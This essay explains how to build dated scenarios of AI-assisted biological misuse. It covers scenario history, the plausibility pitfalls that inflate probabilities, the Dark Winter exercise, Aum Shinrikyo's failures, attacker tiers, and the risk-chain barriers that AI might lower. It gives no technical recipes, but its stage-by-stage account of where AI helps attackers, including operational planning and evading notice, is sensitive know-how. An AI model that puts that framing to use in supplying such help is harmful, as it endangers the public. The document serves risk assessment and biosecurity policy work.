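# Building near-term scenarios of AI misuse in biology: capability thresholds, access conditions and dates

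## Biological AI, misuse and the idea of a scenario

A scenario of AI misuse in biology is a dated, conditional account of how someone might use artificial intelligence to cause biological harm. It states what the AI can do, who can use it and what stands in the way, and then follows the consequences. Real cases are scarce, which is a long-standing reason to write scenarios. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) lists as one of their benefits that they can serve as artificial "case histories" when there are too few real ones. How much readers can learn from an invented case depends on how precisely its author specifies it.

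### What counts as biological AI

Biological AI is any AI that helps with biological work. There are three kinds. General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, find and combine scientific information, help to plan experiments, write code and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological tools, also called biological design tools, are specialised models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. For example, AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and Evo 2 generates new DNA sequences. Agents combine the two. A language model breaks a research goal into steps, uses specialised software for each step and acts on the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes CRISPR-GPT, a gene-editing agent that junior researchers used to plan and carry out successful experiments.

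These categories are starting to merge. Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that they work. Chan and colleagues also point out that software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable than the model alone. A scenario that covers only a chatbot may therefore leave out the most important case, a model combined with tools.

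Nearly all use of these systems is legitimate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. But the materials and techniques of ordinary research overlap heavily with those a weapon-maker would need, so legitimate research and weapons work often differ more in purpose than in technique.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means deliberate harm. It falls under biosecurity, which is about preventing people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful agents, while biosafety is about accidents in the course of legitimate work. According to *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, laboratory accidents are frequent but usually limited in their consequences, whereas misuse is rarer and often more severe.

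Misuse is not always easy to identify. GovAI describes a "gray zone" of hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers who handle dangerous materials at the margins of the normal rules, with intentions that are benign or unclear. AI may increase their number. A misuse scenario excludes them unless someone in it intends harm. It can still include accidents, since illicit weapons programmes have them too and a would-be attacker can cause an outbreak by mistake.

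### One case, five ways of studying it

In a hypothetical case, a small group with no laboratory training wants to start a disease outbreak and turns to AI for help. An analyst could do at least five different things with this case, which people often confuse when they argue about AI risk.

The least detailed kind of scenario is a threat model, which has no dates or plot. It lists the actor (the untrained group), the goal (an outbreak), the path to that goal and the barriers along the path. The path is a risk chain, the sequence of stages that the group must complete before any harm occurs, from gathering information through laboratory work to release. The barriers include the group's lack of practical skill and a supplier's checks on its customers.

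An analyst turns this into a scenario by adding time, events and stated assumptions. For example, in early 2028 a developer releases a model that anyone can download and that can coach a beginner through laboratory problems about as well as an experienced technician. The group, which gave up in 2026 after repeated failures, starts again. It gets further this time, and then needs something from a supplier that vets customers. The scenario then branches on whether the supplier fills the order or refuses and calls the police.

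A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. For example, a forecaster might give a 2% chance that, by the end of 2028, some government publicly confirms an attempted biological attack in which the attackers had substantial help from AI. (The figure is invented, and "substantial" would need a definition before anyone could score the forecast.) A scenario must describe how the attack comes about, which a forecast can leave out, but it need not give a probability.

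A tabletop exercise uses a scenario to prompt discussion. A facilitator reveals the story in stages to health officials, police and staff from an AI company, starting with an unusual cluster of illness and later adding a seized laptop with a record of conversations with a model. At each stage, the participants say what they would do. They may discover that none of them knows whom the company should call, which is useful to learn even if other parts of the story are far-fetched.

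Risk assessment combines likelihood and harm so that a government or company can compare this danger with others and decide what to spend on it. It usually draws on the other four. In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), for example, officials first write a scenario for each hazard, then judge how likely it is within five years and how much damage it would do. They state that the scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. This remains true once the scenario has a probability, since officials who give it a 1% likelihood expect it not to occur.

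### Where scenarios came from

The scenario method began with Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute in California, who told short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner, in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, dates these stories to the late 1940s and credits the name "scenarios" to Leo Rosten, a film-world acquaintance of Kahn's. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, puts the origin in the 1950s and explains that Kahn wanted to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes.

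For Kahn, a scenario was a hypothetical sequence of events, detailed enough to show the "branching points" where a critical choice changes what happens next. Critics complained that scenarios were paranoid, or so remote from reality that they would mislead. Kahn replied that planners are responsible for thinking about how things go wrong, that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device", and that an unrealistic scenario discredits only itself, not the method. The last reply seems too easy. If the method gives no way of telling realistic scenarios from unrealistic ones, it is partly at fault, so tests of plausibility matter.

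Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, took the idea into business. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, traces Shell's use of it to a 1967 exercise that Kahn led and Wack attended with a colleague, Ted Newland. Wack argued that people come to rely on forecasts because they are often right, since tomorrow usually resembles today, but that forecasts fail at the big turning points, when people need them most. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) cites five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in summer 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, when it actually shrank by 1.8%.

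Wack instead separated what is uncertain from what is "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, after heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, we can predict that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days.

Wack also changed the meaning of "scenario". According to Millett, Kahn's scenarios were paths from the present to some future, while those of Wack, and of Ian Wilson at General Electric, were alternative end states. Both senses are still in use. A misuse scenario has to describe a path, as Kahn's did, because safeguards act on the steps along the way, which a description of the end state alone leaves out.

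The best-known way of producing a set of end states is the two-by-two matrix. The planner picks the two drivers of change that are both most important and most uncertain, gives each two possible values, and crosses them to get four futures. Wack describes an early version from Shell's French company, which crossed the availability of natural gas (large or small) with French oil regulation (liberalised or unchanged). Applied to misuse in biology, a matrix could cross how much AI helps beginners with who can get hold of the strongest models:

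| | Developers control who uses the strongest models | Anyone can download the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| **AI gives beginners little practical help** | Checks on users prevent little harm, because there is little to prevent | Access is wide but the danger changes little |
| **AI gives beginners a lot of practical help** | Much depends on how well the developers' checks work | Much depends on barriers outside the model, such as suppliers' checks |

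The table shows that the case for controlling access is much stronger in the bottom row than in the top one. But Wack found that the French matrix did little for actual decisions, because combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting answers. Its value was in raising questions for a better second round. Using only two axes also leaves out every other factor, such as the attacker's skills and the year in the matrix above. The research institute Battelle, where Millett worked, instead built scenarios from as many as 24 factors, using a computer program to work out how each affected the others.

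Scenario planning owes much of its prestige to the story that Shell foresaw the oil shock of 1973. The story has some basis. Kleiner reports that during 1972 and early 1973 Shell's planners were warning colleagues that oil could go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13. Kleiner also concedes that Shell often ignored its own scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* treats the success story as largely a myth that Wack and later consultants built up, and argues that the company used scenarios to influence how governments and the public saw the future of oil. Shell circulated the first batch to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from the oil-producing countries. One famous success, told mainly by insiders, is weak evidence that scenarios help anyone to predict. The history does give readers reason to ask who wrote a scenario and what they stood to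 gain from it, whether they are an oil company, an AI company or a biosecurity campaigner.

Kahn and Wack both refused to attach probabilities to scenarios, and many practitioners still refuse. They argue that numbers imply a precision nobody has, and that teams can agree on what is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, disagreed, arguing that people who claim to treat all scenarios equally drift towards the ones they find interesting, and that having to name a probability makes them explain their assumptions. The dispute may be a matter of taste in corporate strategy, but a government dividing a budget between floods, pandemics and terrorism can hardly avoid judging how likely each is.

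### The reasonable worst case

British national risk planners make that judgement for one scenario at a time. The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then place the scenario on a grid of likelihood, from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), and impact, from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). A future pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood (5% to 25%) and 5 for impact, and the scenario assumes that up to half the population has symptoms.

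An older Cabinet Office method paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives the reason for working this way. If every department describes a "challenging yet plausible" version of its own risk, nobody compares the best case of one danger with the worst case of another. Under the paper's entry test, a risk can qualify if the evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year, or if credible evidence shows that potential attackers have both the intent and the capability and that the country is vulnerable. The second route matters more for AI misuse because there is no long record of past attacks from which to calculate a frequency.

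A reasonable worst case is a single, deliberately severe scenario that planners use to decide how large a response they need. They use a set of alternative futures, none of them the official one, to see whether a policy would work across all of them. Anyone who mistakes a worst case for the expected future will overstate the danger. It is also a mistake to prepare for one bad case and assume that this covers the others.

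Britain made the opposite mistake before Covid-19. According to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and had concentrated more on coping with a disease than on stopping its spread. In July 2024 the Inquiry recommended that the British governments assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. Even after the pandemic, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that the official worst case still took its hospitalisation and death rates from a 2011 influenza strategy. It wanted planners to consider what is feasible as well as what has happened before. That advice matters especially for biological AI, because the worry is that new tools might make feasible what previously was not. The register now includes variations on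 the worst case where they would call for different planning, so the two approaches have moved closer together.

### What a near-term scenario must specify

A usable scenario of misuse has to fix an actor, a capability, an access condition and a date.

The actor comes first because the same model helps some people more than others. Chan and colleagues expect lone individuals to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, but to remain limited by their lack of skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. Insiders, such as laboratory staff, may already have passed the checks that would stop an outsider.

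Capability means what the AI can do for that actor, and the useful measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the best alternative, such as the internet alone. A scenario also needs to specify the task, because measured uplift has differed between tasks. In one set of studies that Chan and colleagues review, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Since "AI helps" is too vague a claim to build a scenario on, many authors state a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they judge the risk to change enough to call for a response. A developer or government that agrees on that response in advance has made an if-then commitment.

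An access condition states who can use the capability, through what channel and with what safeguards. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run or alter it. Under managed access, only users who meet stated criteria get the tool, and riskier tools have stricter checks. For the untrained group, switching between the two could determine whether the scenario is possible at all.

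Giving a scenario a date makes it possible for events to contradict it. The date also lets the author name indicators, which are observable events or measurements that show which scenario is becoming real, such as the release of an open-weight model above the capability threshold.

"Near-term" usually means one to three years ahead, a working convention that is consistent with official practice. The UK government judges the likelihood of most risks over five years but that of malicious ones over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. AI tools are also developing quickly. One inventory that Chan and colleagues cite found almost as many new AI-enabled biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. Beyond three years, assumptions about models become guesswork, while a period of less than one year leaves a government little time to change anything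 in response. Over one to three years, much of the setting is predetermined in Wack's sense, since most of the laboratories that will matter already exist and most of the laws that will apply are already in force. AI capabilities and access to them may change a great deal over the same period, so these are the assumptions to vary first.

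## What makes a scenario plausible

A scenario can have a carefully specified actor, capability, access condition and date and still be implausible. Readers often miss this because the details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to come true.

### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. By this very low standard, it is possible that a complete beginner with a chatbot will set off a pandemic next month. An event's probability is how likely it is, ideally given as a number. Plausibility falls somewhere between the two, and it applies more to the account of how an event comes about than to the event itself. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) counts a scenario as plausible enough if it holds sufficient evidence to be considered "occurrable". Under this definition, a scenario's author has to give reasons why each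 step could happen, and not just point out that nobody has shown it to be impossible.

A plausible scenario can be very improbable, as many of Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios are. Conversely, a hospital manager can be nearly certain that some computer system will fail this year without having a plausible account of which one will fail or why.

Researchers disagree about how far plausibility differs from probability, and Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. On one view, plausible futures include the probable ones and many others, and scenario planners like the idea of plausibility because it lets them consider futures that a forecaster would dismiss. On another view, a scenario is plausible if it fits what has happened before, so plausibility ties people to the past as much as probability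 does. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that planners should stop treating the two as an either/or choice.

Derbyshire and colleagues also tested how people interpret the words. They showed 264 non-specialist graduates diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and Covid-19 deaths, then asked each participant for a high and a low future value for both. Some had to give "surprising" values, some "plausible" ones and some "probable" ones. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £190,000 for "surprising", £90,000 for "plausible" and £75,000 for "probable". For Covid-19 deaths, the "plausible" and "probable" ranges did not differ significantly. Readers may therefore not distinguish a scenario described as plausible from one described as probable.

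A sensible standard for biological AI counts a scenario as plausible if something similar has happened or if somebody has measured that it can. Defining plausible as "like the past" would exclude any scenario that depends on a new capability, however good the evidence for that capability. The standard should also be stricter than "nobody can rule it out", which would admit every scenario.

### Why detail misleads

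Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described the mistake that makes detailed stories so persuasive, and called it the conjunction fallacy. The rule that people break is one of the simplest in probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, because whenever both happen, that one happens too. In one experiment, professional forecasters estimated in 1982 how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A separate group estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have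 read the shorter one as "a suspension without an invasion".

The invasion raised the estimate because it supplied a reason for the suspension. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses a similar example in a talk that Edge published. A flood somewhere in North America that kills a thousand people is more likely than such a flood caused by an earthquake that breaks a dam, but the earthquake version is a better story. Tetlock argues that people answer an easier question, whether the story is interesting, and use the answer as a forecast.

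Scenarios of AI misuse are especially likely to seem more probable than they are, because they depend on so many conditions. Suppose that one depends on eight, including that a developer releases a capable enough model, that the group finds and trusts it, that they get through the laboratory work, and that no supplier or police force stops them. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of holding, a reader will find every step believable, but the chance that all eight hold is about 17% (0.8^8). At 90% each it would be 43%, and at 50% each it would be 0.4%.

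Treating the conditions as independent is a large assumption. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first condition by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. A group that has already succeeded at one hard laboratory task is probably better than average at the next. If the first condition has an 80% chance and each of the other seven then rises from 80% to 95%, the total is 56%, more than three times the figure under independence. A sceptic can also make the total misleadingly low by splitting the path into more stages and giving each a modest probability, without raising the later ones to account for success at the earlier ones.

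A scenario's probability is the probability of one story, but a government cares about the harm, which could come about in other ways. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to the same outcome, each with a 1% chance, the outcome would have a 10% chance. So an author should separate the conditions that the outcome depends on from details that merely illustrate it. The scenario may be impossible if the model's weights never become public, but it makes no difference to the danger whether the group meets in a garage or a rented office.

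### What working through scenarios does to experts

Detailed scenarios can lead even experts to overestimate probabilities. Tetlock, who spent about twenty years scoring political experts' forecasts, tested scenario exercises on them and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Econlib (2006), the exercises concerned the possible break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. The experts gave probabilities for the possible outcomes, worked through increasingly specific stories about how each could come about, and gave probabilities again. Their probabilities for the full set of outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should, but afterwards the average expert's total for Canada was 158%.

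The experts came to find each story more believable without lowering the probabilities they gave the others. Dividing each probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 1, reducing a 20% estimate to about 13%. But this correction is crude because the inflation was uneven. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that it was greater for specialists than for people outside their own field, for stories about change than for stories in which things stayed the same, and for more detailed stories. It was also greater for "foxes", Tetlock's name for flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas, than for "hedgehogs", who hold to one big theory, even though foxes are normally the better forecasters. An open-minded biosecurity specialist imagining how AI might change everything is therefore probably among the people most prone to this inflation.

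It is harder to say whether the exercises also made forecasts less accurate. In Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the foxes' scores got worse, while the hedgehogs' scores did not change because the hedgehogs dismissed the stories that did not suit them. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, which seems right. Canada did not break up, and any method that makes people take change more seriously will look bad where little changes. We cannot tell from two cases how the experts would have done before a real upheaval. The 158%, however, would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada.

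Defenders of scenarios can reply that the method was meant to stop people being too sure of one future, not to produce good probabilities. The evidence that it does this is thin and mixed. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched the literature and found only three experiments on managers' judgement, all with students. In Schoemaker (1993), business students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges around their estimates of figures such as market share, but there was no control group. In Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident in their long-range forecasts than a control group did. In Meissner and Wulf (2013), scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and the students rated their own decisions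 as better.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran their own studies, in which practitioners, including transport planners and company executives, judged real investments in American ports, roads and railways before and after a day-long scenario workshop. In the study at a port, about 70% of individual judgements changed, but average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. In a study at a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. These studies had no control group either, so a day of discussion with colleagues might have caused some of the change. Still, participants hedged more against an uncertain future, as scenario planners hope they will, without a general loss of confidence.

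The port study also found that specialists who had worked with only one scenario tended to change their minds in line with it. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in that scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% across all investments. When the investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% overall. The organisers had assigned the scenarios by lot and had not told the specialists that theirs was more likely than the others. A minister who is shown one vivid scenario about AI and disease may well come to favour whatever would have helped in it.

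Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by setting one bias against another. People are too confident that the future will look like the present, and the conjunction fallacy makes other futures feel more real to them. If so, the inflated probabilities are part of how the method works, and it is a mistake to treat them as estimates. A group that needs probabilities should ask for them separately, over a complete set of outcomes that includes "nothing much happens" and "something we have not thought of", and check that they add up to 100%. Training may also help. *Better forecasting* reports that a forecasting project improved results by teaching people either scenario development or probabilistic reasoning for less than an hour a year, and describes this as a rare success for training against bias.

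### Checks an author can apply

A general feeling that a scenario is plausible is a poor guide, so its author has to test it step by step. Five checks catch most problems.

Every step in a scenario needs a precedent or a measurement of that particular step. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) criticises an early study in which students with no scientific training used language models to plan a biological attack. The study concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group with only internet access. When RAND researchers included one in a study with 45 participants, the plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, so their results are weak evidence about current ones, but the criticism of the method still holds. Peppin and colleagues also point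 out that studies of planning do not show that anyone could carry out the plan, so analysts need to look at the whole risk chain.

The actor's aims and means should match those of people who have actually existed. Actors who combine the ambitions of a doomsday cult, the skills of a state laboratory and the low profile of a loner are hard to find in the historical record. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, addresses this by restricting the scenario to individuals and very small groups and by studying past bioterrorism cases. Where there is no precedent, Righetti uses reference classes, which are sets of comparable events in other fields. An author can still include an unprecedented actor, but should say so and treat the scenario as less plausible as a result.

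A plausible scenario includes failures and delays, because real projects run late, equipment breaks and people fall out with each other. If everything works the first time, the author has in effect assumed an unusually lucky attacker. The untrained group that gave up in 2026 and tried again in 2028 is more believable for having failed. The failure also makes the scenario more informative, because the author has to explain what changed in between.

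A scenario should also include what defenders would do. Suppliers ask questions, AI companies suspend accounts, relatives call the police and doctors notice strange illnesses. They sometimes miss things too, so a scenario should not assume that they are always alert or always inattentive. The author should decide what each of them would probably do as the plot develops.

Last, the result should not depend on a single hidden assumption. Changing each assumption in turn, within the range that informed people would accept, shows whether the conclusion still holds. Outsiders can help because authors rarely notice their own assumptions. Righetti had six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, put their own figures into a numerical model of the scenario. Disagreement among reviewers shows which assumptions to examine, but agreement proves little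 because they may share a mistake.

### Dark Winter

Dark Winter, the best-known bioterrorism scenario of its time, does badly on some of these checks, and its defenders can reasonably answer only part of the criticism. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies ran the two-day exercise with several partner institutions in June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the scenario, attackers release smallpox in shopping centres in three American states and infect about 3,000 people. Within two weeks of the first diagnosis there are 16,000 cases in 25 states, and the vaccine is running out. The players then see a worst-case projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by the fourth generation of infections.

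That projection rests on one number. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, so 3,000 cases became 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million. Other researchers used much lower figures. Meltzer and colleagues, who published a smallpox model in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* later in 2001, assumed three. Gani and Leach, writing in *Nature* the same year, estimated between 3.5 and 6 from historical outbreaks. Because the number is multiplied at every generation, the difference is enormous:

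| New infections caused by each case | Cases in the fourth generation, starting from 3,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 81,000 |
| 6 | 648,000 |
| 10 | 3,000,000 |

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, made this dispute part of a much wider attack in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005). Leitenberg argued that American officials and experts had greatly exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism, helped by exercises such as Dark Winter. In Leitenberg's view, their designers started from a country's vulnerabilities and assumed an attacker who could exploit them, without asking whether any known group had the necessary skills. Leitenberg also thought the publicity could do harm, and cited a memo in which al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become interested in such weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were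 to make.

The designers had already answered the narrower point in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002). They took the figure of ten from outbreaks that followed the arrival of smallpox in Europe between 1958 and 1973, choosing those most like the exercise, which was set in winter, in a population with little immunity and among doctors who did not expect the disease. They added that smallpox has no fixed rate of spread, because the rate depends on circumstances, and that the 3 million was a projection for a country that failed to contain the outbreak. They meant the exercise to show leaders what decisions they would face and did not offer it as a prediction.

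This is a fair defence of ten for the first round of infections, when nobody yet knows what is happening. It works much less well for the third and fourth rounds, when everyone knows about the outbreak, patients are in isolation and frightened people are staying at home. Keeping the figure at ten then means assuming that the defenders have mostly stopped responding. Calling the result a worst case is honest, but the studies of scenarios and judgement suggest that an audience will remember the million deaths without remembering that they were a worst case.

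Dark Winter's finding that the vaccine stockpile was too small did not depend on the disputed transmission rate. The players had about 12 million doses and found that this was far too few. Meltzer and colleagues, who used a rate of three, disagreed greatly with the exercise about the size of the epidemic but still concluded that the country should hold about 40 million doses. Leitenberg's objection about the attacker is harder to answer. Dark Winter contains almost nothing about how anyone obtained the virus or managed three successful releases, because its subject was the response. It is therefore very weak evidence about how likely such an attack was.

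### Aum Shinrikyo as a check

A scenario about AI misuse cannot leave out the attacker in this way, because its purpose is to show what AI does for the attacker. The obvious historical comparison is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that wanted to kill large numbers of people and had far more resources than most terrorists. It had thousands of members, a lot of money, its own buildings and several trained scientists, including a biologist with postgraduate experience. Its biological attacks failed, but an author inventing such a group in 1990 could easily have written that they succeeded.

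*Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Danzig et al., 2011), which draws on interviews with imprisoned members, describes the sect's repeated failures with botulinum toxin and anthrax between 1990 and 1995. None of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. The anthrax that the sect released from a building in Tokyo in 1993 turned out to be a strain used in animal vaccines. The sect failed partly because it lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from laboratory work and cannot easily get from reading. Its secrecy and odd management made things worse.

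Aum easily passes the check on aims and means, so passing it establishes little on its own. A scenario in which a poorer, less skilled group does better needs an exact account of which of Aum's problems AI would have solved and which it would have left. Saying that the model helps is not enough, and neither is giving the group better information if its real difficulty was that nobody could tell good work from bad.

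The case does not support complacency either. The police did not stop the biological programme. They were slow to investigate a religious organisation, and the authorities took years to realise what the neighbours had smelled. The case is therefore a good precedent for a scenario in which defenders miss the warning signs, though not for one in which the weapon works first time. The sect also turned to chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Danzig and colleagues compare living with such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty but some are loaded.

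Hindsight makes Aum's failure look more inevitable than it was. Scenarios can help correct this, since Tetlock found that imagining how past events might have gone differently helps people remember how uncertain things once seemed. An author could ask what would have had to change for the sect to succeed, and whether current AI could have made that change. But LeCompte notes that the experts who imagined alternative histories also assigned probabilities that added up to well over 100%, so the exercise is better for finding the barriers that mattered than for judging how close Aum came to succeeding.

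## The actor and the barriers that AI would lower

A scenario writer has to decide who the actor is before asking what AI would change. Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings and trained scientists, so the problems that defeated it may not be the ones that would defeat a student working alone.

### Fixing the actor

A scenario fixes its actor by stating how many people take part, what training they have, how much they can spend, where they work and what they want. Righetti sorts possible attackers into five tiers by everything except motive:

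| Tier | People and training | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1 to 5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree | A basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1 to 5 people with relevant doctorates | Possibly a university laboratory | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million |
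| Moderately capable group | More than tens of people with relevant doctorates, plausibly with state links | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team from industry and universities, probably with state links | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion |

Spending is a poor guide to ability. According to estimates that Righetti collects, Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, while South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme and Iraq about $80 million.

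How much an actor gains from AI depends partly on their training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. A specialist from a neighbouring field can use AI to fill a gap in their expertise, while an expert in the right field mostly gains speed and help with troubleshooting. State programmes may gain least relative to their existing capabilities, but they have the staff and equipment to exploit even a small improvement.

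Motive determines whether an actor makes an attempt and what they need. A blackmailer may need only a believable threat. Someone who wants an epidemic must accept that it could reach their own side, which deters most armies and many terrorists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries instead about people who would like to kill on a large scale but have so far lacked the ability.

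Motive also covers how long the actor will keep trying. Righetti estimates that only about one in six would-be attackers who put in a month of effort would still be working after six months. AI that could make a beginner competent after two years of practice would therefore help very few of them.

### The risk chain

The risk chain has the same broad stages for every actor. The actor forms an intent, plans, acquires materials, produces the agent and releases it. If the disease is contagious, the agent then has to spread. A failure at one stage can send the actor back a stage or two.

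CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides a similar pathway into planning stages and physical stages, and maps policy tools onto the steps. A language model can do much of the planning, but it needs human hands or laboratory equipment for the physical work. Outsiders also have more to notice in the physical stages, such as purchases, premises and people falling ill.

Early research mostly did not test whether better access to information leads to success at later stages. When Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, they found no empirical study that showed such a link, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now out of date, and researchers have begun to fill the gap. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study, tested people with no laboratory experience on laboratory work,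 to separate gains in skill from gains in knowledge. The larger trial with 153 novices followed, and Righetti's report connects test results to every stage from intent to spread.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the large trial covered only one threat model, a novice working in a laboratory. It adds that studies of AI helping expert teams with new designs will be much harder to run. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side.

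Going through the chain stage by stage can correct first impressions. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. The scientist said it would be easy. Ouagrham-Gormley then asked the scientist to describe each stage, and as the list of necessary skills and people grew, the scientist decided it was not so simple. American veterans reacted the same way.

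By contrast, Tetlock's forecasters gave outcomes higher probabilities after working through detailed stories. The results probably differ because the forecasters imagined how an outcome could come about, while the weapons scientists listed what each stage would require. A scenario's author should do both.

### Three barriers

Righetti identifies three technical "hard steps" for a lone attacker or very small group trying to start an epidemic, and for each names a kind of AI help that could make it easier.

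"Virus Discovery" would help an actor find a dangerous agent. Experts disagree about how likely the known candidates are to cause an epidemic, and discovering a new one would take major scientific work. An actor who chooses the wrong agent could fail to cause an outbreak even if every other step succeeds.

An "AI Lab Coach" would help with laboratory skill by explaining procedures and working out why an experiment failed. Righetti rates this barrier as hard, like the first, but the experts interviewed for the report disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses.

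An "AI Ops Coach" would help with operational planning, which includes obtaining materials, running a laboratory without attracting attention and carrying out the release. Righetti rates operational planning as a medium barrier. Many interviewees thought it was a much lower barrier than the laboratory work, but added that lone terrorists are often incompetent and make operational mistakes.

No single barrier stops every attempt, and removing one would not make success certain. If *d*, *l* and *o* are the chances of getting past the discovery, laboratory and operational barriers, each given success at the ones before, then:

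P(success) = *d* × *l* × *o*

Suppose that each of the three probabilities is 10%, an invented figure. The chance of success is then 0.1%. If AI raises the laboratory figure to 50%, the total rises to 0.5%, and if AI also raises the operations figure to 50%, the total reaches 2.5%. The two fivefold improvements multiply to a twenty-fivefold one, which is why Righetti studies combinations of capabilities. But the total cannot exceed the smallest of the three figures. If discovery stays at 10%, the chance of failure is still 90% even with perfect help on everything else. A scenario in which AI helps a group with its laboratory work therefore also needs an account of how the group chose an agent that would spread.

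### Widening the pool and raising the ceiling

AI could let more people do what only experts can do now, and it could increase the worst harm that a skilled actor can do. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) links the first risk mainly to language models, which provide explanations and coaching, and the second to biological design tools, which might one day help specialists create agents worse than any in nature.

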